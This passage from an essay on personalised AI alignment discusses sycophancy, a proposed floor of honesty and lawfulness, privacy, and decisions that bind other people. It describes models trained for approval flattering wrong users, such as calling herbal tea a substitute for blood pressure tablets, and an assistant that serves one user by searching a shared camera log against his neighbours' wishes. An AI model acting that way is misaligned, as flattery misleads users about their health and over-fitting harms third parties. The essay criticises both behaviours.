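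Flattery is harder for users to correct because they tend to enjoy it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. A detailed profile of a user makes flattery easier by showing the model what that user would like to hear.

Suppose a man whose profile mentions a strong belief in natural remedies asks whether a herbal tea can replace his blood pressure tablets. An assistant could respect his values by taking the question seriously and discussing diet and exercise before drugs, while still telling him plainly that the tea won't replace the tablets. If it told him the tea was a good substitute, it would be changing the answer as well as the presentation. He might rate that reply more highly, and the rating would go into his profile.

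### How far an assistant should adapt

The argument for letting an AI system adapt to its user without limits is that any limit lets somebody else decide which of the user's values count, which is the problem personal models were meant to solve. Jiang and colleagues describe alignment with individuals as the fullest form of pluralism, but even they want safeguards against manipulation and loss of independent thought. So the practical dispute is mostly about where the limits should be.

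Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no user or population can lower. An AI system should aim to solve the user's actual problem, and it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. Within these limits, it can freely adapt its language, formality and assumptions about diet. It can also adapt its advice where reasonable values compete, such as independence and duty to one's family. But it may not treat a bribe as acceptable just because bribes are normal where the user lives.

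The floor also excludes kind lies. An assistant might find that exaggerating the benefits of a treatment makes patients more likely to take it. Kazeev and Phan rule out the exaggeration even if the patients do better, because they treat honesty as a limit on how a system may pursue good outcomes, not as one benefit to weigh against others. The assistant may choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor would. By the same reasoning, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

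Kazeev and Phan argue mostly about whole populations, and some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe that and still hate it. Their figures from Iraq and Lebanon are more relevant, because fewer than half of respondents said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. The argument is simpler for a single user. The man with the herbal tea wants lower blood pressure, so an assistant that flatters him will fail by his own standard.

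But people also disagree about the floor. Critics can call it a product of one Western tradition, and Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from within a tradition. They reply that each part of the floor is judged by a standard other than popularity: accuracy by facts, competence by results, honesty by the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness by predictable, impersonal rules.

This reply is convincing for accuracy, because whether the blood pressure tablets work does not depend on what the user believes. It is less convincing for competence, because people disagree about which results matter. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide which results matter, and treat a dispute over the goal as one of the trade-offs on which a system may adapt. Lawfulness raises the problem of unjust laws. They answer that they mean applying rules predictably and equally, not obeying every statute,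 but two users could still disagree about whether an assistant should help someone evade a particular law.

People who value honesty can still disagree about what it requires when privacy conflicts with transparency. European law gives people the right to have some old information about themselves removed from search results. Kazeev and Phan count such removals as strategic incompleteness, which their definition of honesty forbids, so they advise developers to comply as narrowly as the law allows and to disclose that they have done so. Someone with a twenty-year-old conviction could reply that leaving it out deceives nobody who has a right to know, and that a notice that something has been removed defeats the purpose.

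The floor doesn't cover privacy. An assistant could tell Nadia's manager about her father's collapse and still be accurate, honest and within the law. Unless the developer had added a separate rule against it, only Nadia's profile would stop the assistant.

### Choices that bind other people

The news about the collapse was also her father's to share. Suppose he had told the hospital not to inform his son. A perfect profile of Nadia would still correctly predict that she wants her brother to know. But that prediction would not give the assistant authority to overrule her father, because knowing what Nadia would choose doesn't settle whether the choice is hers.

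Personal models avoid averaging only when each person can have a separate result. Nadia can have a blunt chatbot while her brother has a gentle one. But the residents of the building with the lobby camera can't each have their own log, and three friends can't each decide who sees the same photograph. Even if the nurse's and the accountant's assistants modeled them perfectly, the assistants would reproduce their users' disagreement. The residents would still need a vote, a negotiation or some other rule to settle it, and the profiles could only provide better information for that decision.

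Better information about a user may even make things worse for everyone else. The accountant gives little weight to his neighbours' privacy. An assistant that closely fits his values will argue for the open log, search it whenever a parcel goes missing, and tell him who was in the lobby at the time. The nurse never agreed to any of this, and correcting her own profile won't keep her out of his searches.
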